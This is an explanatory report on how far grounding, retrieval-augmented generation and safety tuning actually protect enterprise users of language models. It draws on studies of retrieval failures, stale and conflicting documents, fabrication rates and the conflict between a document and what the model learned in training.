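# Limits of grounding, retrieval-augmented generation and safety tuning as protections in enterprise use of language models

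## What the three protections are and what each is meant to do

Grounding, retrieval-augmented generation and safety tuning are three measures that organisations rely on when they use large language models. A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, and whatever it retains is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters normally contain nothing from a company's internal files or about events after training ended. The model can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and it can also produce text that helps someone commit a crime.

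Grounding bases a model's answers on specified source material. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection for text related to each request and gives that text to the model. Safety tuning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce content or take actions that its developer considers harmful.

Two parties are responsible for these measures. The provider trains the model and does the safety tuning, while the deployer puts the model to use and usually chooses the documents, the search and the instructions. The EU's AI Act defines these roles a little differently. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, and a provider is anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds a staff assistant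 on a bought-in model can be both.

### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave she can take. Before she types anything, the system has already split the corpus (the handbook, the policies, the benefits pages) into passages short enough to search and compare. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Vector Stores* gives a default length of 800 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Neighbouring passages share 400 tokens, so a short rule cut off at the end of one passage still appears whole in the next.

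The retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Semantic search uses a trained encoder to convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts on similar subjects. It can therefore rank a passage headed "Time off for new parents" high for a question about parental leave, even if the passage never uses that phrase. OpenAI describes a search tool that uses both methods. It rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into several searches, re-ranks the results and passes on at most 20 passages by default. In Microsoft's version, which the company calls agentic retrieval, a language model plans the searches.

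The system then joins the best passages to an instruction and to the question, and the model writes its answer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the whole procedure as a formula:

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

Here q is the employee's question, and D_k is the set of k passages the retriever ranked highest, {d₁, d₂, …, d_k}. The paper's experiments used k = 5. The instruction is i, for example "You should only use the following documents." The symbol ⊕ stands for a template that joins these parts into one text, the model's context. G is the language model and r is its response. Without retrieval the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′ and no documents.

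G is the same model in both formulas. RAG changes the model's input but not its parameters, so everything the model learned in training remains available to it while it answers from the handbook. The instruction to use only the documents is also text in the context. It makes some continuations more likely than others, but it can't block the model from using what it learned in training.

Microsoft describes the same sequence for its widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user enters a prompt, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents the user has permission to open, adds what it finds to the prompt, and sends the expanded prompt to a language model.

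RAG is therefore one way of grounding an answer. Google Cloud defines grounding as the ability to connect a model's output to verifiable sources, and recommends RAG as the way to do it. Grounding does not always require a search. An employee who pastes a contract into the assistant and asks for a summary has grounded the answer by hand. A deployer can also run a support check, which automatically tests whether the finished answer follows from its sources.

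### Where the method came from, and why firms took it up

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected BART, a text-writing model with 400 million parameters, to a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. They trained the model jointly with the part of the retriever that encodes questions. Deployers can skip this training and give passages to a finished model. On Natural Questions, a standard factual question set, the best version gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion parameters and no documents scored 34.5%, or 36.6% after extra training suited to such questions. People also compared 452 pairs of short texts, one written with retrieval and one without. They judged the text with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of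 the pairs and the other in 7.1%. In the remaining half, they saw no winner or did not agree.

Their test of updating explains more of why the method later appealed to businesses. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each office. Using the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. Using the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the researchers paired one year's documents with the other year's leaders, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Swapping the documents changed the answers without any retraining, though close to a third were wrong even with the right documents. These are small models by today's standards, and the difference between the runs matters more than the accuracy of any one run.

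For a company, the equivalent is replacing last year's leave policy with this year's. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025 about why their firms had chosen RAG. Six mentioned saving time, five mentioned fewer hallucinations or more reliable output, and three mentioned the ease of adding and updating company knowledge. Ten of the 13 systems mainly answered questions, one of them from HR documents like those in the parental-leave example. Most were still prototypes. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own network, so the study is better evidence of what the reasons are than of how common each one is.

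Retrieval also has a privacy benefit. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) points out that a firm can use proprietary data without building it into the model's parameters. Because the documents remain ordinary text, the assistant can also show an employee the paragraph behind its answer. Wang, Cheng and Chang (2026), in *From Documents to Decisions*, a review of enterprise systems, consider this traceability close to a precondition for formal use, because an answer that nobody can trace to a source is hard to use in a compliance decision, however well it reads. They also think it too simple to assume, as enterprises often do, that connecting internal documents to a search is enough to deal with hallucination.

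Vendors' technical documentation tends to describe the benefit in two ways. Google Cloud writes that grounding "reduces the chances of inventing content", which is a claim about frequency. Microsoft's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* says enterprises can "constrain" generative AI to their own content, which a buyer could easily take for a stronger promise.

### Safety tuning

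Safety tuning comes built into the model that the deployer receives. After the main training run, the provider trains the model further on demonstrations of good responses and on human ratings of its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the main approach among developers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the same series of reports, say the aim is for models to refuse harmful requests, give truthful information and decline tasks beyond their abilities. The provider decides what counts as harmful. An and colleagues tested models against 16 categories based on OpenAI's policy, including malware, adult content, political campaigning, tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. A general list like this does not include rules specific to one employer, such as a ban on discussing a planned merger. Deployers can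 add their own safeguards, such as input and output filters, monitoring and human review.

A safety-tuned model refuses to write malware because the request is harmful. An assistant that tells an employee it found nothing about parental leave in the corpus also refuses, in this case because it lacks evidence. The two refusals look alike in a log of unanswered questions, but they need different fixes.

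### A guarantee and a lower failure rate

A guarantee is a property that holds for every input under stated conditions. Copilot's access rule is an example. According to Microsoft, Copilot reads only data that the signed-in user has permission to open, and ordinary access-control software applies that rule whatever the user types. The rule protects data only if the software works as described and the permissions are correct. If someone has left the salary spreadsheet open to all staff, any employee can still get the salaries even though the rule holds.

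A lower failure rate is an average over a particular set of inputs. When An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, without retrieved documents, an automatic safety judge labelled 0.3% of the responses unsafe. That is a very good result, but it still means about 17 unsafe responses, and the rate may not hold for other questions, wording or settings.

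All three protections make failures less frequent. RAG gives no statistical guarantee that its output is factual, as *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes, so its error rate has no proven upper limit. For safety, researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a model will satisfy certain conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such proofs do not yet scale to large models, and they assume that the model will face the same circumstances in use as in testing.

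### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful if the supplied documents support it, and correct if it is true. Suppose the handbook in the corpus gives 16 weeks of parental leave, but the company raised the figure to 20 in January without replacing the file. The answer "16 weeks" is then faithful but incorrect. If the model was trained on the company's press release about the change, it might instead answer "20 weeks", which is correct but unfaithful because the handbook doesn't support it.

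Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, express the relation between the two as a sum:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

P(true) is the probability that a given claim in the answer is true, and the upright bar means "given that the claim is". In an invented example, if 95% of claims are faithful, 98% of the faithful ones are true and 60% of the unfaithful ones are true, then about 96% of all claims are true. If the handbook goes out of date, so that only 80% of the faithful claims are true, the total drops to 79%. Making the model perfectly faithful would then raise it only to 80%. Greater faithfulness improves correctness only where the documents are more accurate than the model's own memory, as they usually are for a company's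 leave policy. Lewis and colleagues warned that no outside source of knowledge is ever likely to be entirely factual.

A model can repeat a good document accurately and still give the wrong answer. Fadeeva and colleagues point to models that pick the wrong item from the right text. For example, the assistant might quote the handbook's figure for adoptive parents to an employee who asked about a birth.

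Some researchers use "hallucination" for any statement that the retrieved text doesn't support, while Fadeeva and colleagues reserve it for false statements. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classification schemes in the literature. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore measure different things, and the "20 weeks" answer could count as a hallucination in one study and a success in another.

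### Four kinds of harm

The employee's assistant could do harm in four ways. It could make a false statement, which might lead her to plan her child's first months around the wrong number of weeks of leave. It could produce dangerous or forbidden content, such as working malware for a colleague who asks for it, or personal investment advice that the firm has no licence to give. It could disclose confidential material, such as a manager's note on someone else's illness that turns up in a search for "leave". The *Systematic Review* warns that a retriever can expose such files if nobody enforces strict access controls. And if the assistant is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, it could take a harmful action, such as filing the leave request for the wrong dates or emailing it to the whole department. One firm in the interviews by Brehme and colleagues was already extending its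 system to create support tickets, and four of the 13 interviewees expected RAG systems to gain the power to make decisions.

Faithfulness and correctness matter mainly for harms caused by false statements. The note about a colleague's illness may be accurate, and the assistant may reproduce it exactly, but showing it to the wrong person still causes harm. Malware is also more harmful when its code works. The table below matches each protection to the harms it is meant to reduce.

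| Harm | Grounding | RAG | Safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Main aim | Main aim, above all for recent and company-specific facts | Secondary aim, through training for truthfulness |
| Dangerous or forbidden content | Not an aim | Not an aim | Main aim, for content the provider counts as harmful |
| Disclosure of confidential material | Not an aim | Keeps company files out of the model's parameters; access control is a separate measure | Secondary aim, for requests the provider counts as harmful |
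| Harmful actions | Not an aim | Not an aim | Secondary aim, for actions the provider counts as harmful |

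## When the search misses or returns the wrong documents

RAG can fill gaps in a model's knowledge only if the right passage reaches its context. An employee who asks about parental leave gets a good answer when the retriever picks the current rule from the handbook. When it picks something else, the model may still answer confidently from that text.

### How a retriever ranks text

Many keyword searches use a scoring formula called BM25. For each word of the question that occurs in a passage, it adds

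w × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is how many times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, L̄ is the average length, and k₁ and b are adjustable settings. Each further occurrence adds less to the score than the one before, and each occurrence adds less in a long passage than in a short one. The weight w is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. If 50 passages in a corpus of 10,000 contain "parental" and 2,000 contain "leave", the weights are about 5.3 and 1.6, so "parental" counts for much more. A passage that uses only the phrase "time off after a birth" scores zero for both words.

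Semantic search compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces. The system stores an embedding for every passage in advance. It then encodes each incoming question, multiplies the question's numbers by the matching numbers in each passage's embedding, adds up the products and returns the k passages with the highest totals. An embedding's length, called its dimension, is usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026). In single-vector search, the usual kind, one embedding has to represent the whole passage. Multi-vector search keeps an embedding for each token and compares the question's tokens with the passage's one by one.

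A re-ranker is a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores the pair. It is more accurate than the initial search but much too slow to run on a whole corpus, so it only re-orders the top results of that search. It can't add a passage that the initial search missed.

Researchers measure retrievers by recall, the share of the wanted documents that the search returns. Recall@10 counts only the first ten results.

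### When the corpus lacks the answer

If a company has no written rule on leave for foster parents, a retriever set to return five passages will still return five, all about other kinds of leave. In that case, the model should decline to answer because it lacks evidence.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured how often models do. They call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The answer need not be true, so an out-of-date handbook that gives 16 weeks of leave counts as sufficient. They labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand and found the context insufficient in 45.2% of them. On those pairs, five models from 2024 responded as follows.

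| Model | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

These percentages come from only 52 cases, and current models may do better. Retrieval also made the models refuse less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Much of that drop is desirable for a deployer, since the documents often supplied the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any context at all makes a model more confident.

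Blocking answers to every question that lacks sufficient context would also block correct ones. On larger question sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of these questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing between a few options. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%. A strict block would probably stop fewer correct answers in a company's assistant, because the model can't answer a question about an internal leave policy from memory.

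### When the search misses a document that is there

Some questions need several documents. An employee who works part-time and wants to add holiday to her parental leave may need the leave policy, the holiday rules and the part-time rules. If the retriever has a 90% chance of finding each document, independently of the others, it finds all three about 73% of the time. With five documents, this falls to 59%. To find all three 95% of the time, it would have to find each one 98.3% of the time. The misses may not be independent, and then the chance of finding all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

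There is also a mathematical limit on which combinations of documents a single-vector search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a corpus of n documents and a search that returns k of them. They required that for every possible set of k documents, some question vector should return exactly that set, with each wanted document scoring at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. If all the vectors have length 1, the dimension d must satisfy

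d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is short. Take two different sets. One contains a document i that the other lacks, and the other contains a document j that the first lacks. The first question vector must score i above j by 2γ, and the second must do the reverse, which forces the two vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

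For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 12 dimensions when k = 2, 52 when k = 10 and 3,296 when k = 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an assistant that fetches ten passages, though real systems need more than the minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents and k = 2, where the theoretical minimum is 4. The theorem doesn't identify which sets of documents can't be retrieved, and it doesn't cover searches that are allowed some mistakes.

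The LIMIT test set has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two documents match. The matching pairs cover nearly every possible combination of the same 46 documents. The single-vector models tested struggled to get even 20% of the matching documents into their first 100 results.

Other kinds of retriever did much better. BM25 was close to perfect, since it in effect gives every word its own dimension. But on the 46 documents alone, its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the things people liked with synonyms, leaving it below most of the single-vector models. A multi-vector model did far better than the single-vector ones but did not solve the task. A newer multi-vector method, in *No More K-means* (2026), found 78.6% of the wanted documents within its first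 five results, while single-vector models found less than 5%. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some ranking tasks single vectors must grow exponentially with the size of the task, while multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a re-ranker, read all 46 documents at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly, but reading every document at once is practical only for a small collection.

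The theorem probably explains little of the failure on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents, yet models with thousands of dimensions did badly. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used the known answers in 20 datasets to work out a good vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents, but the encoders they tested rarely found more than 50%. One encoder trained on some of the LIMIT questions handled those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the relevant documents for new questions. Longer embeddings would not fix that, but running keyword and semantic search together, as OpenAI's search tool does, at least gives the system two methods with different weaknesses.

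### Outdated documents

A search can work as intended and still return an outdated document, such as last year's handbook. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as medical advice that the authorities later withdrew. They first asked models each question without documents, then gave them a document supporting the old answer, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. With the outdated document, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had first answered correctly. This can happen without an attacker, because such documents were accurate when written.

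Telling the model to follow the retrieved document can make this worse. Without that instruction, outdated text overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. With it, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The same models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they could use evidence well but were poor at detecting when it was out of date.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a current date set either before or after the rule changed, and the answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A re-ranker that favoured recent documents reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. A company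 could therefore mark the old leave policy with its expiry date, though removing the file from the corpus is simpler and doesn't depend on the model.

An old handbook left in place can still cause wrong answers after the new one is added. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that old passages lowered accuracy even when the retriever had also returned the current ones. Old passages on their own did more harm than having no relevant passage.

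### Documents that contradict each other

Old and new versions are one source of contradiction, and the web has many more. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes Seal-Hard, a set of 254 factual questions for which Google returns either a mix of right and wrong answers or no right answer. The hardest 111, called Seal-0, are all questions that five earlier models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Because the questions were chosen for difficulty, scores on ordinary questions would be much higher.

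GPT-5, released in 2025, answered 63.8% of Seal-Hard questions correctly with search and 37.8% without. On Seal-0 it scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same year, did worse on Seal-Hard when the researchers put Google results into its prompt, falling from 22.4% to 11.0%. GPT-5 ran its own searches, while DeepSeek-R1 could use only the results it was given, so the way results reach the model may matter as well as the model's ability.

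Search results with no right answer lowered scores somewhat more than conflicting results did. OpenAI's o3 scored 30.0% when the results had no right answer and 34.7% when they conflicted, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1% and 12.5%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 also did slightly better without any search on the questions with conflicting results, so part of the gap between its two scores comes from the questions themselves.

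Fetching more documents makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds misleading ones. Pham and colleagues placed one helpful document first, followed by others that only looked relevant. Increasing the number of misleading documents from 12 to 30 cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9%, while the newer GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. People find these questions hard too. On a sample of 50, five graduate-level researchers with free use of Google averaged 38.8%, and o3 scored 28.0%. By May 2026 the highest score on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard was 57.4%, by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, though newer models may have been trained on the published questions.

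### The right kind of document about the wrong thing

A firm may have hundreds of non-disclosure agreements that differ only in names, dates and a few terms. If an employee asks how long the agreement with one supplier lasts, nearly every agreement will have a passage that fits the question.

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, ran a standard RAG search over 362 documents, using questions about such agreements. More than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong document. Splitting documents into passages is part of the cause, because a clause from the middle of a contract often doesn't name the parties. The researchers had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters and added that summary to the start of each of its passages before encoding. This greatly reduced the number of passages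 from the wrong document, although it remained comparatively high for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. Generic summaries worked better than ones designed with two legal experts.

The study counted passages and did not test final answers, so the right clause could still have been retrieved along with the wrong ones. But an answer drawn from the wrong agreement is hard to spot, because it accurately reflects a real contract and cites a plausible passage.

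### Agents that search again

Much of this evidence comes from systems that search only once, but an agent can read the results, notice what is missing and search again using different words. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Microsoft. The model can send up to five versions of a query at a time, look for phrases inside a document, and open it to read up to 1,800 lines. It must answer after at most 15 rounds, and it used fewer than five tool calls on average.

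On BRIGHT, a set of questions that often share few words with the documents they need, recall@1 rose from 8.4% with a single search to 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage a little, because Microsoft's search engine gives up some quality for speed. The best embedding model reached 27.8% in one search. On FinanceBench, 150 questions about company filings that average around 140 pages, ordinary RAG answered 24% correctly and the agent 92%. A model given the right pages directly got 94%, so on this test the agent came close to the result of a perfect search.

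Each FinanceBench question concerns a single document. The agents did much worse on a part of BRIGHT where each question has about seven relevant documents, with a recall@1 of 4.8% to 7.1%. Even a perfect search would score only about one seventh, because recall@1 counts only the first result, but BM25 alone reached 5.4%, which is within the agents' range. Suresh and colleagues attribute the weakness to a design that reads a few documents closely instead of covering many.

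A retriever that finds each document 90% of the time would find it 99% of the time in two tries if the second search were as good as the first and independent of it. It would then find all three documents in the earlier example 97% of the time. Real searches overlap too much to improve results by that amount. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 recorded agent runs and found that 7.6 of the ten results were new in the second search, but only 3.9 on average from the eighth search onward.

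How much an agent recovers also depends on the task. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the agent found the needed document only after the first round for 18 of 120 questions. On some others, its new queries led it away to plausible but wrong evidence. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) gave agents the vaguer task of finding papers that could inspire new research. About half of the wanted papers appeared in none of an agent's searches, and about two-thirds of the rest appeared in the first search.

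Choosing the next search more carefully can help an agent deal with difficult results. *Seer* (2026) describes a method that compares several possible next steps before running one of them. The method raised a 397-billion-parameter model's score on the Seal-0 benchmark from 31.5% to 40.5%. But an agent can't find a foster-leave rule that nobody wrote, however many times it searches, and if it finds only the old handbook, it has the same problem as a system that searched once.

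Repeated searching also uses more tokens. Microsoft's agent used 2.6 times as many as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench. In trials before release, Suresh and colleagues therefore sent complex questions to the agent and simple ones to ordinary RAG. A question about the number of weeks of parental leave looks simple, so it would probably get only a single search.

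## When the answer departs from the documents

Even when the search puts the current leave policy in the model's context, the model can give an answer that the policy doesn't support. It may fill a gap in the policy with something it learned in training, or give a figure from its training instead of the one in the document.

### Why the instruction does not confine the model

The instruction to use only the policy makes some next tokens more likely but rules none out. If the policy grants 16 weeks of leave, "16" becomes by far the most likely number in the answer, but "12", a common figure elsewhere, keeps some probability. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that a model that gives every string a positive probability, as language models commonly do, must sometimes produce a false string.

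When the policy answers the question directly, the chance of this may be tiny. It is larger when the policy says nothing. If the employee asks whether she keeps her company car during leave and the policy doesn't mention cars, the right response is to say so. But the model has learned from many HR pages that do answer such questions, so a typical company's rule is also a likely continuation. (The same stored knowledge can supply harmful content that appears in none of the documents.)

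### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to both stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate its training text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model can't work out a birthday it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

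The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model writes false statements, and err_class is the rate at which the classifier is wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is also small after the first stage of training. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write many false ones. A company's internal rules are an extreme case, because the model has normally never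 seen them.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing. Retrieval leaves the model with fewer questions to guess at, but the same scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer.

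Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each test question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so answering pays only when the model is more than 90% sure. A deployer can use the same rule to compare models before buying one, setting t according to how much harm a wrong answer about leave would do.

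Putting such a threshold in the instructions of a finished model may not work as well. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust their answers to it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### How often models invent answers

Invention is hard to measure with ordinary documents, because someone has to establish that the answer is missing. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes RIKER, a method that starts from the facts instead. A program first fills a database with invented but consistent facts, which for a set of leases include the landlords, tenants, rents and the clauses that each lease has or lacks. Templates then turn the database into documents in varying styles, without a language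 model. The questions come from the same database, so a program can mark the answers without a human or an AI judge. Because the facts are new, no model can have memorised them.

Some questions are about a fact in one document, and others require the model to combine information from several. Trap questions are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document lacks. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that the model answers with invented information.

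Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used this method on 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Roig put the documents directly into the context, so retrieval failures could not cause errors. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks tokens), processing 172 billion tokens in total.

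With 32,000 tokens of context, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Roig gives a typical rate of 5–7% for top-tier models and about 25% for the median model. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate was 3.19%, and only five of the 26 models tested stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10%. These rates are from each model's best temperature setting, so a deployer who hasn't tuned the temperature should expect somewhat higher rates. The table shows seven of the models.

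| Model | Facts located, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
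| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

Five of the seven models with the lowest fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens are missing from the 200,000-token test because they don't support contexts of that length. The best comparison is therefore among the 11 models that took all three tests. All of them fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but the increases varied widely. GLM 4.6 rose from 7.0% to 69.5%, while Qwen3 Next rose from 7.0% to only 10.3%. A deployer can't tell from a model's advertised maximum context length how much more it will fabricate as the context grows.

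Many RAG systems use much shorter contexts than those in the study. By default, OpenAI's search tool passes at most 16,000 tokens to the model, half the shortest length tested. The results for long contexts matter more when an employee pastes in a stack of contracts, or when an agent opens one document after another.

A fabrication rate measures how often a model invents an answer when the documents don't contain one. If one question in ten has no answer in the documents, a model with a 6% fabrication rate invents answers to 0.6% of all questions, and a model with a 25% rate does so for 2.5%. A company can estimate its own share of invented answers by multiplying the model's fabrication rate by the share of employees' questions that its documents can't answer.

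### Locating facts and admitting that they are missing

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B located facts about equally well, but Llama fabricated answers to nearly half of the trap questions and GLM to 3.4%. Roig concludes that locating facts and resisting fabrication are distinct abilities. To resist fabrication, a model has to notice that no passage matches the question and say so instead of giving a plausible answer.

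Locating facts and avoiding fabrication are somewhat related abilities, since all seven models with fabrication rates below 10% also located more than 90% of the facts. But a high score for locating facts is a poor guide to the risk of fabrication, and many tests of document question answering measure only how well a model locates facts. A company that tests an assistant only on questions its handbook answers could choose Llama 4 Maverick, which located 96.7% of the facts, and not discover that it invents answers to more than a quarter of the questions that the documents don't answer.

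Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the version with 8 billion parameters fabricated 40.0% of the time, the 70-billion version 49.5% and the 405-billion version 26.5%. The GLM models did much better at 32,000 tokens. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from how a developer trains a model, though the study didn't examine training methods. The inference fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring.

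Deployers often try to prevent fabrication by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. In 53% of the 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, a higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate. The differences were mostly small, but they show that randomness isn't the main cause of fabrication. A fabricated answer can be the most likely one. At long context lengths, a temperature of zero also made some models repeat themselves endlessly. GLM 4.7 did so in 2.6% of its responses at 200,000 tokens, compared with 0.05% at the highest temperature.

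Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and no one has yet repeated the study with another method. It covers only English and no closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Its synthetic documents are also tidier than a real company's files. Roig describes extracting known facts from them as necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones.

### When the document contradicts what the model learned

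The facts in RIKER are new to every model, so they can't conflict with anything the model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) created such conflicts on purpose in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They altered the answer in the document, for example by multiplying a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10, and tested six models from 2024.

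GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% when given the correct document. On news too recent for its training, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%. On drug doses, it rose only from 57.8% to 86.3%, so about one answer in seven was still wrong even with the correct dose in the context.

Wu and colleagues then looked at cases where either the document or the model's memory was right, but not both.

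| Model | Followed a correct document over a wrong memory | Followed a wrong document over a correct memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 52.9% |

The models resisted absurd errors better than plausible ones. The maximum daily dose of one psychiatric drug was 30 mg, but without the document GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When the document gave the dose as 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45. When the document gave it as 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to its original wrong answer of 20. A model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its own answer. For each ten-point rise in the probability it assigned to that answer, it became between 1 and 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

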